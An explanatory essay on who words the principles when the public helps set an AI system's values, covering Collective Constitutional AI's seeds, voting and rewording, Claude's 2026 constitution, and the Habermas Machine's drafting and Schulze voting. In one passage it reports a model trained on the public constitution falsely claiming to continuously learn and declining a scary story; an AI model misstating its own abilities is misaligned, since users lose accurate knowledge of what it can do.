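# Who writes the candidate principles when the public helps set an AI system's values: participants or a model?

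## What is a candidate statement, and why does it matter who writes it?

A candidate statement is a short text, such as "The AI should not lie", that the organisers of a public consultation ask participants to accept, reject, rate or rank. Some AI developers now ask members of the public which principles an AI system should follow, and people can vote on a principle only after somebody has put it into words. This drafter can be a participant, an organiser or a language model.

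A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It learns from vast quantities of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone does not make a usable assistant, so developers train the model further, a process called fine-tuning that Lazar and Manuali (2025) describe in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They continue until the model can hold a conversation and keep to certain norms, which the developers have to get from somewhere.

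One way to set an AI system's values is to write them down. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) objected that the usual approach relied on tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two answers was better, more data than anyone could read and summarise. For judgements about harm, they used roughly ten written principles instead, which they called a constitution. In the first stage of training, the model answers a provocative request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its own answer using a principle and rewrites it. After several rounds, each with a principle drawn at random, the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model compares two answers to the same request and picks the one that better fits a principle. These picks are used to train a separate preference model to score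 answers, and the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The wording of a principle becomes part of the question that the model answers repeatedly during training, so changing "harmful" to "offensive" changes that question each time. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had chosen their own principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

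Constitutions have since become longer. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company behind that method, replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for each value. Its model, Claude, uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI uses a comparable text, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. A sentence from the public may therefore become an amendment to a long document rather than one line in a list.

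*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model on principles from a sample of American adults, argues for consulting the public because the values language models express tend to reflect a limited slice of society, and because the people who suffer harms are well placed to recognise them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey of over 1,000 people, begins from the view that "no single person or institution should define" ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Some critics dismiss such company-funded projects as "democracy-washing". Lazar and Manuali note the charge but prefer to judge the projects on their own terms. That seems right here too, since the problem of who writes the statements arises whether the process is sincere or cynical.

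### Five steps, and who can do each

A value-setting process is any procedure for deciding which principles an AI system should follow. When it involves the public, it has roughly five steps, each of which a person or a model can carry out.

1. *Choosing the question.* Organisers usually do this. Huang and colleagues asked participants what rules an AI should follow. OpenAI instead showed people requests that its researchers had selected, each with four possible answers, and acknowledged that the selection shaped the feedback. Models can help with the phrasing: the online dialogue platform Remesh suggests rewordings of an organiser's question to make it less slanted, according to Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*.
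2. *Writing candidate statements.* On Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements, participants type them in. A model can write them instead, working from participants' opinions or from an organiser's instructions alone.
3. *Voting.* People vote, but in a large consultation nobody can read every statement. Some platforms fill the gaps by predicting how a person would have voted on statements that he or she never saw. Goldberg and colleagues consider this useful and risky, partly because participants may feel that the software has disenfranchised them.
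4. *Selecting.* Somebody picks a scoring rule and a cut-off, and arithmetic does the rest. A model can take over more of the work. In one of the procedures that OpenAI tried, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec, and an automated test kept those that brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings of answers.
5. *Rewording the winners for training.* Participants find it natural to vote on sentences of the form "The AI should not do X", while Constitutional AI in its original form needs instructions that begin "Choose the response that". Huang and colleagues did this conversion by hand. A model could do it in seconds.

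Developers can use people for some steps and models for others, so calling a whole process "human-led" or "AI-led" is not very informative. Drafting also continues after the vote, when a person or model rewords the winning statements in the last step.

### Degrees of authorship

Several cases fall between a sentence that a participant typed and one that a model wrote without prompting from any member of the public. The table shows six of them, all expressing the idea that a chatbot should be honest. The first four wordings come from material that Huang and colleagues published, and the last two are invented for illustration.

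| Who worded it | The statement about honesty |
|---|---|
| A participant, in his or her own words | "Ai should not lie" |
| A participant, with a moderator's corrections | "The AI should not lie" |
| An organiser, as a seed statement to start the process off | "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity" |
| Several participants, whose statements a person or model merged | "The AI should be reliable, honest, and tell the truth" |
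| A model, from participants' opinions | "The AI should tell the truth even when it is unwelcome, and admit when it does not know" |
| A model, without participants' opinions | "The AI should be truthful, well calibrated and transparent about its limitations" |

The order is only approximate. A merged statement keeps more of the public's language than a seed statement, but a participant may feel more ownership of a seed they fully endorse than of a clumsy merger. Still, each way of producing a statement has its own difficulty.

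Correcting a participant's statement looks the most harmless. In the honesty example, the correction was only a capital letter and an article. But Huang and colleagues also expanded "Never sexually harass" into "The AI should never sexually harass users", which is easier to read but slightly narrower, because the participant had not specified who must not be harassed. Models can also make corrections, and Goldberg and colleagues describe tools that suggest better wording for a participant's own statement. Such a suggestion has an advantage over a moderator's edit, at least if the participant can reject it.

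The 2023 process used seed statements because participants in pilots without them were often confused and proposed things outside its scope. The drawback is that the public may have contributed only votes to a popular statement. A reworded version of the seed in the table appears in what the researchers call the "Public" constitution, although they thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference to the final output.

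The researchers merged similar statements after the vote, so people who had approved "The AI should tell the truth" never saw the longer sentence that absorbed it. Conversion for training then turned that sentence into an instruction to pick whichever answer is most "reliable, honest, and close to the truth". The word "lie" appears in none of the constitution's seventy-five principles. These changes may have lost something of value, because a ban on lying is a different rule from an instruction to prefer the more truthful of two answers. A model can follow the instruction even when both answers contain falsehoods.

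Older methods, such as those of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, measure support for a fixed list of options. As Lazar and Manuali point out, a language model can also write new options, which may win wider support than any on the list. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for finding common ground on political questions, works in this way. But when a model drafts from people's opinions, it is harder to trace a phrase to its source. In the invented example, a reader of the finished statement cannot tell whether the words "even when it is unwelcome" came from a participant who was tired of flattery or from the model, which might have added them because sentences about honesty often contain them.

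Developers already draft some principles without any participants. The title page of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) lists "several Claude models" among the authors, and Anthropic reports that it sought feedback from outside experts and input from earlier versions of Claude. The public did not vote on that document, but organisers could put a similar text to a vote. If 90% of participants approved it, the tally would look the same as 90% approval of something a participant wrote.

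### A fair count of a limited list

Participants can choose only among the statements in front of them, so whoever writes them influences the result, even when everyone votes freely and the organisers count every vote correctly.

The drafter can change which principles pass even when the voters' views stay the same. Suppose a hundred people vote on principles for a chatbot, and a statement needs 67 approvals to pass. Ninety-five would approve "The AI should not lie", 70 would approve the stricter "The AI should not lie, even to spare someone's feelings", and 25 would approve "The AI may soften the truth to spare someone's feelings". If the drafter offers only the first statement, it passes, but the constitution doesn't address white lies, so the model's handling of them depends on how it interprets "lie" in training. If the drafter adds the second, the constitution also forbids white lies.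 If the drafter offers only the third, no rule on honesty passes.

Political scientists have long studied this kind of power, which they call agenda-setting. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes earlier theoretical work in which an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial influence if everyone votes sincerely, but considerably less if everyone votes strategically. The article argues that this work considered too narrow a class of agendas, and that under the procedures legislatures actually use, the agenda setter has more influence even when voters are strategic.

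These results apply only partly to a Polis-style process. They concern legislatures that reach one outcome through a sequence of votes, where the order of the motions can decide which of them survives. In a Polis-style process, people judge each statement separately and many can pass, so controlling the order gives much less advantage. Some of that advantage returns if the organisers cap the number of winners, because one statement can then displace another. Choosing which statements go on the list gives an advantage regardless of order.

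The wording of a candidate statement can matter as much as whether it is included. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give the example of the 1995 referendum on Quebec's sovereignty. It failed by about one percentage point, and the question left doubt about what a "Yes" would have mandated. Canada later passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough. AI constitutions have a similar problem. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different interpreters applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time, so even an overwhelming vote for a principle can leave much of its effect undecided.

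In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements attracted no broader support than precise ones, although they had expected ambiguity to help. Ambiguity appeared to soften strong agreement rather than win over opponents. They measured ambiguity with simulated readers and describe the analysis as preliminary, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that drafters can collect votes with vague sentences that each reader interprets differently. A drafter's influence probably comes more from framing, meaning what a statement mentions, omits, stresses and treats as settled.

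Both ways of filling the list have advantages. People who favour having a model draft the statements hope for clear text and wide coverage. Public submissions include duplicates, nonsense and sentences too garbled to vote on, and Goldberg and colleagues estimate that making sense of a single large dialogue typically takes dozens of hours of skilled labour. A model can read every submission, and it can propose a position that many participants would accept but none wrote down. Goldberg and colleagues also warn that models sometimes invent content and struggle to represent minority groups' opinions, in which case the coverage would be narrower than it looked.

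People who favour participants as drafters want principles in the public's wording. Goldberg and colleagues value dialogue platforms partly because decision-makers see the range of views "expressed in the public's own terms", and those terms can carry distinctions that an editor would remove. Participants who draft can also fill gaps. If the list leaves out white lies, a participant can add a sentence about them for the others to vote on, which would be impossible if participants could only approve or reject a model's draft.

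## How did Anthropic turn sentences written by the public into a constitution?

Anthropic ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for society to shape AI development. About a thousand American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers turned the most widely accepted ones into a constitution. They also released the statements and votes, so readers can trace individual sentences from the vote to the training instructions and see who changed them.

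### A thousand people and 1,127 statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because the researchers depended on the company's demographic tools. Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter had attracted spam. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. That assumption seems optimistic, because hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest than reading about the technology and talking about it. The participants were probably more interested in AI than Americans in general.

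The consultation ran on a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform that governments and academics have used to find out what large groups think. Participants vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on statements and do not debate with each other. The organisers required people to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one of their own. This cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

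The organisers first wrote 21 seed statements. Seven drew directly on the constitution Anthropic was then using to train Claude. The others ranged from the bland ("The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible") to the contentious ("The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities"). The organisers tagged possible seeds by type, such as promoting good behaviour, avoiding bad behaviour or being potentially controversial, and chose a fairly even mix of types.

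Participants then submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The published average is 34, which may be a mistake, since that is about the number of votes per statement.

After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of the number submitted. Huang and colleagues reported in their October 2023 announcement of the project that the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria fixed beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and sentences too garbled to understand, though it rewrote statements instead of deleting them where possible. It also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. The technical reason is sound, but the statement also expresses a value, and people can reasonably disagree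 about whether an AI should inform on its users. The finished constitution doesn't address that question.

### How a statement won

Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups, which are clusters of people who voted alike. This is meant to guard against a large group getting its favourite statements adopted over a smaller group's objections, which could have happened if the researchers had simply counted approvals.

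The software starts with a table of votes, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal components analysis compresses the table into two dimensions while keeping as much of the variation in the votes as it can. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, where people with similar votes land close together. K-means clustering then divides the participants into groups. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This produced two groups, with 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B.

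The group sizes add up to 1,094, which is 92 more than the 1,002 participants. They probably include people who were later removed as invalid. In the 2023 announcement, Huang and colleagues noted that their picture of the groups showed the data before they removed invalid participants and comments. The 2024 paper gives the same sizes without that note. The final groups were probably a little smaller, but the published sizes are good enough to show how the scoring works.

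A statement's score is its group-aware consensus, or GAC:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over all opinion groups *g*

Here *s* is the statement, and P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "Agree" on it. The score lies between 0 and 1. With two groups, it is one group's probability multiplied by the other's. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

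In an invented example, 90% of Group A and 50% of Group B approve the statement "The AI should stay out of politics", while 75% of each group approve "The AI should suggest further reading".

- Staying out of politics has the approval of about 637 people in Group A and 193 in Group B, which is 76% of everyone. Its GAC is 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45.
- Suggesting further reading has the approval of 75% of everyone. Its GAC is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

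Staying out of politics wins narrowly on a simple count but loses clearly on group-aware consensus (GAC), because half of Group B did not agree with it. Group size does not affect the GAC score, so if the groups swapped their views on politics, overall approval would fall to 64% but the GAC would still be 0.45.

Neither statement would have entered the constitution, since the effective threshold was 0.723. To reach it, a statement needed about 85% approval in both groups, or at least 72.3% in one group if everyone in the other agreed. With three groups, a statement with equal support in each would have needed about 90%. The method protects a minority only if it shows up as a cluster, so dissenters scattered across both groups get no protection.

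The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.723 so that the public constitution would have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one, in which they counted 95. Two of them separately broke the public's statements down into distinct ideas and then resolved their disagreements. The researchers took statements in order from the highest GAC until they had 95 ideas, and the last statements they took scored about 0.723. They wanted a constitution of similar length and density because they had not changed the training algorithms and did not know how well these would work with something very different. The similarity also made the two constitutions easier to compare. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that no threshold was the true one. They could, for example, have kept every statement and given those with higher scores more weight in training. Under the method they chose, the number of public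 statements included depended on how many ideas Anthropic's constitution contained. If it had contained 60, fewer statements would have qualified with the same votes.

A high threshold was workable because people mostly agreed. The median GAC was 0.70, so slightly fewer than half the statements cleared it. The median polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, was 0.25. A statement would get that score if 87.5% of voters agreed with it and 12.5% disagreed. One of the few divisive or unpopular proposals was "AI should be an ordained minister".

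### From winning statements to training instructions

Three people independently looked for overlapping statements and agreed on how to merge them. They did this because the model trains on one principle at a time, drawn from the list, so an idea that appears in five principles has more influence than an idea that appears in one. Some participants had repeated an idea only because Polis had not shown them the earlier version, and the researchers did not want to give the idea extra weight for that reason. But repetition can also mean that many people care about an idea. Huang and colleagues conceded that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have "better preserved majority opinions", and they were not sure that they had made the right choice. Anthropic had not removed repetition from its own constitution in this way, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

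In the last step, the researchers put each statement into the form "Choose the response that...". They considered keeping the public's sentences intact by telling the model to choose the response most consistent with a statement, quoted in full. They decided against this because it departed from a style they knew worked. So the training method did not strictly require rewording at this step, although caution was understandable in an experiment nobody had tried before.

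The table follows two principles through the process, one from participants and one from a seed.

| Stage | Obeying the law | Threats and aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's existing constitution | – | "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" |
| Statement put to the vote | "AI should be law-abiding" and "The AI should never override the law" (both from participants) | "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive" (seed) |
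| After merging | "The AI should be law abiding" | No merger |
| Public constitution | "Choose the response that is as law abiding as possible" | "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" |

In the principle about the law, the researchers dropped "never" when they merged the two statements and added "as possible" when they applied the template. As with the ban on lying, these changes turned a prohibition into a matter of degree. For the principle about threats, the organisers took a sentence from Anthropic's constitution, rephrased it as a seed statement, put it to the vote and converted it back into the original sentence.

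Some mergers changed whom a statement applied to, as well as how strong it was. "AI should only be used as a tool for good" is a rule for people who use AI. The researchers combined it with two statements about the AI itself, which produced an instruction for the model to prefer the response "most oriented towards the good". The published record of these mergers is useful, but it lists two sentences about asking for clarification beside the principle about accepting different types of people, evidently by mistake.

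Even so, much of the public's language survived. The finished constitution has principles favoring the response that is "least scary", the one that has "the least jealousy towards humans", and the one that is "least nasty and least leads a person on". A company's lawyers or a language model would be unlikely to write these phrases. The constitution also contains principles that few people would vote against but that give a model little guidance, such as preferring the response with "the most good qualities".

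### Did the seed statements matter?

Huang and colleagues thought the seed statements had made little difference, because there were 275 statements in the end and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

A rough comparison of the published lists shows that nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the public constitution, in nine of its 75 principles. In four of these principles, the researchers blended the seed with a participant's statement. In the other five, the content comes from the seed alone. One participant had proposed "AI should help the human as much as they possibly can", but the researchers treated this as a duplicate and kept the seed's wording about being as helpful "as possible". The argument about exposure does not cover cases like these, because a seed can win votes and enter the constitution even if it does not influence what anyone else writes.

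The seeds may have influenced the other statements too. The earliest participants had little besides the seeds to vote on, and under the 30-vote rule they had to vote on everything available before adding a statement. The first contributors had therefore just read the organisers' examples, and their own statements became examples for later participants.

None of the eight seeds that the organisers had tagged as potentially controversial was approved, but nine of the other thirteen were. The organisers could evidently predict which of their sentences most people would accept. They used this to include a range of views, but a drafter with an agenda could use it to get particular sentences approved.

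Anthropic's own constitution also influenced the result. Five of the seven seeds based on it won, which complicates the comparison between the two documents. One of the five, a principle about human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, is the first example of agreement in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The American participants approved Anthropic's idea, but they did not arrive at it independently. The researchers described the public constitution as largely "self-generated", with a principle borrowed from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as the one exception. But the principles on human rights and on torture go back to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, by way of Anthropic's constitution and the seeds. Both of the "conflicting public statements" that the researchers quoted to illustrate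 a lack of consensus were also seeds, one favouring the common good and the other individual liberty.

Some evidence also supports the researchers. About 43% of the seed statements made it into the public constitution, which is not obviously higher than the rate for other statements. Removing the five principles that derive from Anthropic's constitution would reduce the overlap between the two documents by only a few percentage points. No seed mentioned disability, yet several participants asked for an AI that is accessible to disabled people, and this became one of the most distinctive principles. The public constitution's emphasis on balance came less clearly from participants, because one seed said the AI should be careful about "balancing both sides" of political controversies. A second run with different seeds would help show how much the seeds influenced the result.

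"Written by the public" is accurate for the constitution's general character but too strong for its text, roughly an eighth of which contains the organisers' ideas or words. "Publicly-designed", which Huang and colleagues used in a December 2023 policy memo, is probably also too strong, since the public designed neither the procedure nor the format. Their other term, "publicly sourced", is more accurate. Participants supplied most of the ideas and many of the phrases, and everything in the constitution derives from a sentence that both opinion groups approved. But the researchers produced the final wording, and no participant voted on it.

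### Two constitutions and two models

To compare the documents, the researchers labelled each principle with a word or two, such as "objectivity", and looked for matches. They found that roughly half the concepts overlapped. This estimate depended on judgement. For example, they counted a public principle against sexual harassment as a borderline match for an Anthropic principle that mentions harassing responses.

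The public put more emphasis than Anthropic did on objectivity and impartiality, on accessibility, and on encouraging good behaviour rather than discouraging bad behaviour. Its constitution also has a principle in favour of creativity, which Anthropic's lacks. Anthropic had principles against posing as a medical authority and against saying things unsuitable for children, which have no close match in the public version. It also had three about not offending non-Western audiences. The seed statement on non-Western perspectives did not qualify for the public constitution, which is perhaps unsurprising in an American sample. The largest difference may be on long-term risk. Fifteen of Anthropic's 58 principles concern threats to humanity or an AI's desire for power, self-preservation or an identity of its own, while the public constitution has only a handful on these subjects.

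People approved each statement separately, so the approved statements could contradict each other. One public principle favours the response most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", while several others favour responses that avoid hateful, dangerous or extreme content. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts, and wrote that these trade-offs would need "much more human input and care".

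Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model from 2023, so the scores below are of historical interest as measures of ability. The comparison is still informative because very few experiments have isolated the effect of a publicly sourced constitution.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
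| General knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. The 22-point gap on harmlessness is small and means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues called the difference "only just statistically significant", although their earlier announcement had reported no significant difference.

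The clearest result in the other direction was that the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias. It was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The difference was largest for disability and physical appearance, and the researchers thought the public's emphasis on accessibility might explain the result for disability. When they compared the models' answers with opinion surveys, neither model leaned more to one side of American politics than the other model did. The public model's answers matched those of every political group less well, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

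In individual conversations, a short phrase in a principle could affect the model's behaviour. When asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, in line with the principle favouring the response that is "least scary". When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landings were real, while the other model replied that it had no view. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model falsely claimed to "continuously learn and improve", while the other model correctly said that it could not. The relevant principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes", which a model can satisfy by saying that it learns, although a participant who wanted an AI to learn from its mistakes presumably did not want it to pretend. The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the examples do not show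 how often such differences occur.

The constitution's wording was only one influence on the models. Early versions of both models apologised for inappropriate and harmful behaviour when a user just typed "hey", because the training data put too much weight on harmlessness. Huang and colleagues fixed this by changing the weighting, and found that the weighting mattered far more than they had expected. They also used the same training prompts for both constitutions, and later thought this was probably a mistake, since some public principles may have had little to do with those prompts. None of their tests directly measured how well a model followed its constitution.

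### Who wrote Claude's constitution in 2026?

Anthropic did not build its next constitution from public statements. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document, which was published in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and took the lead in revising a draft from autumn 2025. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology, and Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also contributed significantly.

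The Claude models listed among the authors commented on drafts, and according to Anthropic "in many cases they provided first-draft text" for the human authors. Employees decided what to keep. In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, members of the public wrote the first drafts and researchers edited them.

Anthropic's detailed acknowledgements do not mention the statements from the 2023 consultation. Three of the researchers behind that consultation, Deep Ganguli, Esin Durmus and Alex Tamkin, gave feedback on the new text. Seventeen outsiders also commented in detail, including a Catholic bishop, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the philosopher Will MacAskill. They advised as individuals, and Anthropic's staff decided what to do with their comments.

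Anthropic's constitution for Claude is mostly explanation, so it would be awkward to assemble from short public statements. Anthropic also wrote it mainly for Claude to read and chose precision over accessibility. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, described such a text as more like a guide to raising a model than a law for it to obey.

Anthropic has continued to consult people in other ways. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026), it described discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and said it hoped the discussions "might inform" the constitution's content. It also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* presents their answers as examples of how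 AI already benefits individuals.

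## How does the Habermas Machine draft a group's statement, and do people prefer it to a human's?

In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public wrote sentences and researchers edited them. With the Habermas Machine, participants write down their opinions, a language model turns these into candidate statements, and the participants then rank the statements and criticise the winner. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports tests with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

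The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The system uses caucus mediation, in which a mediator hears each party in private and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Participants in the experiments never spoke to one another, so they did not deliberate in the usual sense.

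### From private opinions to drafts

Groups usually had five members, who spent about an hour discussing three questions about British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. A language model also helped write the questions. The researchers gave it 175 of their own as examples, used it to generate 10,000 more, and had about 5,500 left after vetting.

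For each question, members had five minutes to write their opinion in private. The opinions averaged 65 words and typically contained a position and a reason for it. The software passed all of them to the *generative model*, a version of DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues had fine-tuned it on group statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it can produce many different texts from the same opinions, and the system used it to generate 16 drafts.

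A draft can contain ideas that nobody submitted. An explainer titled *Habermas Machine*, which draws on the article's supplementary materials, describes a group that discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first vote mainly opposed compulsion and suggested that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, a compromise no member had mentioned. Supporters of model drafting hope for this kind of result, since the members might never have had that option if they could only choose among their own opinions. The model also added policy content to what is supposed to be the group's view, although the members could vote on it and criticise it.

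### An election with predicted votes

A *personalised reward model* predicts how much each member would agree with each of the 16 drafts, so members do not read them all. The model is a much smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers. It takes the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score. For a group of five, the system computes 80 scores, then uses them to predict how each member would rank the drafts.

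To train the reward model, the researchers used rankings from earlier participants. They broke each ranking down into pairs, such as "this person preferred X to Y", and fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(X preferred to Y) = e^*r*(X) / (e^*r*(X) + e^*r*(Y))

Here *r*(X) is the score the reward model gives to statement X for that person. If X and Y have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of 50%, and if X scores one point higher than Y, it gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

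This specialised training mattered more than size. On the same prediction task, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger and newer model, did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. Gemini was prompted but not fine-tuned, and it dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would predict people's rankings.

The system must then combine five predicted rankings into one decision. An earlier version, described in Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues' *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), combined predicted scores instead of rankings, using a *social welfare function*. The utilitarian function takes a draft's average score, while a function inspired by the philosopher John Rawls takes its lowest. Suppose the predicted scores of three members are 7, 7 and 1 for one draft, and 5, 5 and 4 for another.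 The utilitarian function picks the first draft, which has the higher average (5 against 4.7), and the Rawlsian function picks the second, which has the higher minimum (4 against 1). A third function multiplies the scores, much as group-aware consensus multiplies approval rates. In practice, the choice of function made no reliable difference to the participants' average or lowest ratings.

The 2024 system uses rankings instead. In the essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and his co-authors explain that averaging scores assumes, questionably, that the strength of one person's preference can be compared directly with another's. Averaging may also reward participants who exaggerate, whereas in a ranking, a member who detests a draft can only put it last.

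The system combines the rankings with the *Schulze method*, which compares every pair of drafts. If one draft beats each of the others head-to-head, it wins. There may be no such draft, for example if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory, so if A beats B by 4 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 2, the chain from A to C has a strength of 3. A draft wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

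Here is an invented example, in which five people discuss the voting age and the model has produced three drafts:

- A: keep the voting age at 18.
- B: lower it to 16 for local elections only.
- C: lower it to 16 for all elections.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

B beats A by 3 to 2, because the two supporters of C and the member in the middle all prefer B to A. B also beats C by 3 to 2, so it wins even though it would have come last in a count of first choices.

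Now suppose the model never writes B, the compromise that most members would prefer to A. Three of the five members prefer A to C, so A wins and the group's statement supports keeping the voting age at 18. This happens even though no member has changed their mind and the election is as fair as before.

A wrong prediction can have the same effect. If the reward model misjudges the member in the middle and predicts the ranking A, B, C, then A beats both rivals by 3 to 2. The group might then never see B, even though it was among the drafts. The system partly guards against this by repeating the procedure. In the standard version, members see four statements, each the winner of a separate simulated election among 16 drafts. They can correct a bad prediction if a better statement is among those four, but the system discards about 60 other drafts before anyone in the group reads them.

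The Schulze method does prevent similar drafts from splitting the vote. This matters because drafts that a model bases on the same five opinions are likely to resemble one another. Suppose that three members favour a compromise, two favour a rival, and the model has written three slightly different versions of the compromise. If each of the three members prefers a different version, the rival wins a count of first choices with two votes, against one for each version. Under the Schulze method, every version of the compromise beats the rival by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

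The Habermas Machine does nothing to supply a missing option. Tessler and his co-authors acknowledge in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that the system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse or representative. It only kept the model from submitting exactly the same text twice.

Generating more drafts may not fix this. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) rebuilt the Habermas Machine with the open model Gemma 2 9B and varied the number of drafts from one to 50. The statements did not clearly improve. On a measure computed by Gemma, where lower is better, the average was 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50. No people rated the statements, and a different reward model might have picked better ones. But the result fits the worry that many samples from one model may repeat the same few ideas in different words.

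### What the members do next

Members rate each statement they see on two seven-point scales, one for how much they agree with it and one for the quality of its argument. They also rank the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the members' own rankings.

Each member then writes a critique of the winner, again in private. The generative model produces new drafts from the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. The reward model again predicts how each member would rank the drafts, now using their critique as well as their opinion. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the winners of the two votes. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

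Members never edit the text themselves. A member who objects to a phrase can ask for a change, but whether it happens depends on the generative model, the reward model and the other members' votes. In the compulsory voting session, the revised statements differed from the original winning statement only in minor details.

The ratings are useful alongside the rankings because a ranking shows only which of the available statements people like best. One of four statements would still win even if the group disliked them all. Group-aware consensus instead requires a statement to reach an absolute level of approval, so every statement could fail.

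### The test against human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of about six. They randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. After some training, the mediator read the others' opinions and wrote a group statement. Mediators earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred, which could raise their pay by roughly half. The other members then compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine.

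Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and groups, the machine's estimated chance of being preferred was 57.5%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Participants also rated the machine's statements higher, with the odds of a higher rating about 36% greater for agreement and 54% greater for quality.

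The machine's advantage is real but modest, since the human mediators won more than 40% of comparisons. Its advantage in speed was much larger, as it needed seconds and the mediators needed several minutes. Tessler and colleagues consider being able to run discussions quickly, fairly and on a large scale more important than any "superhuman" skill at mediation.

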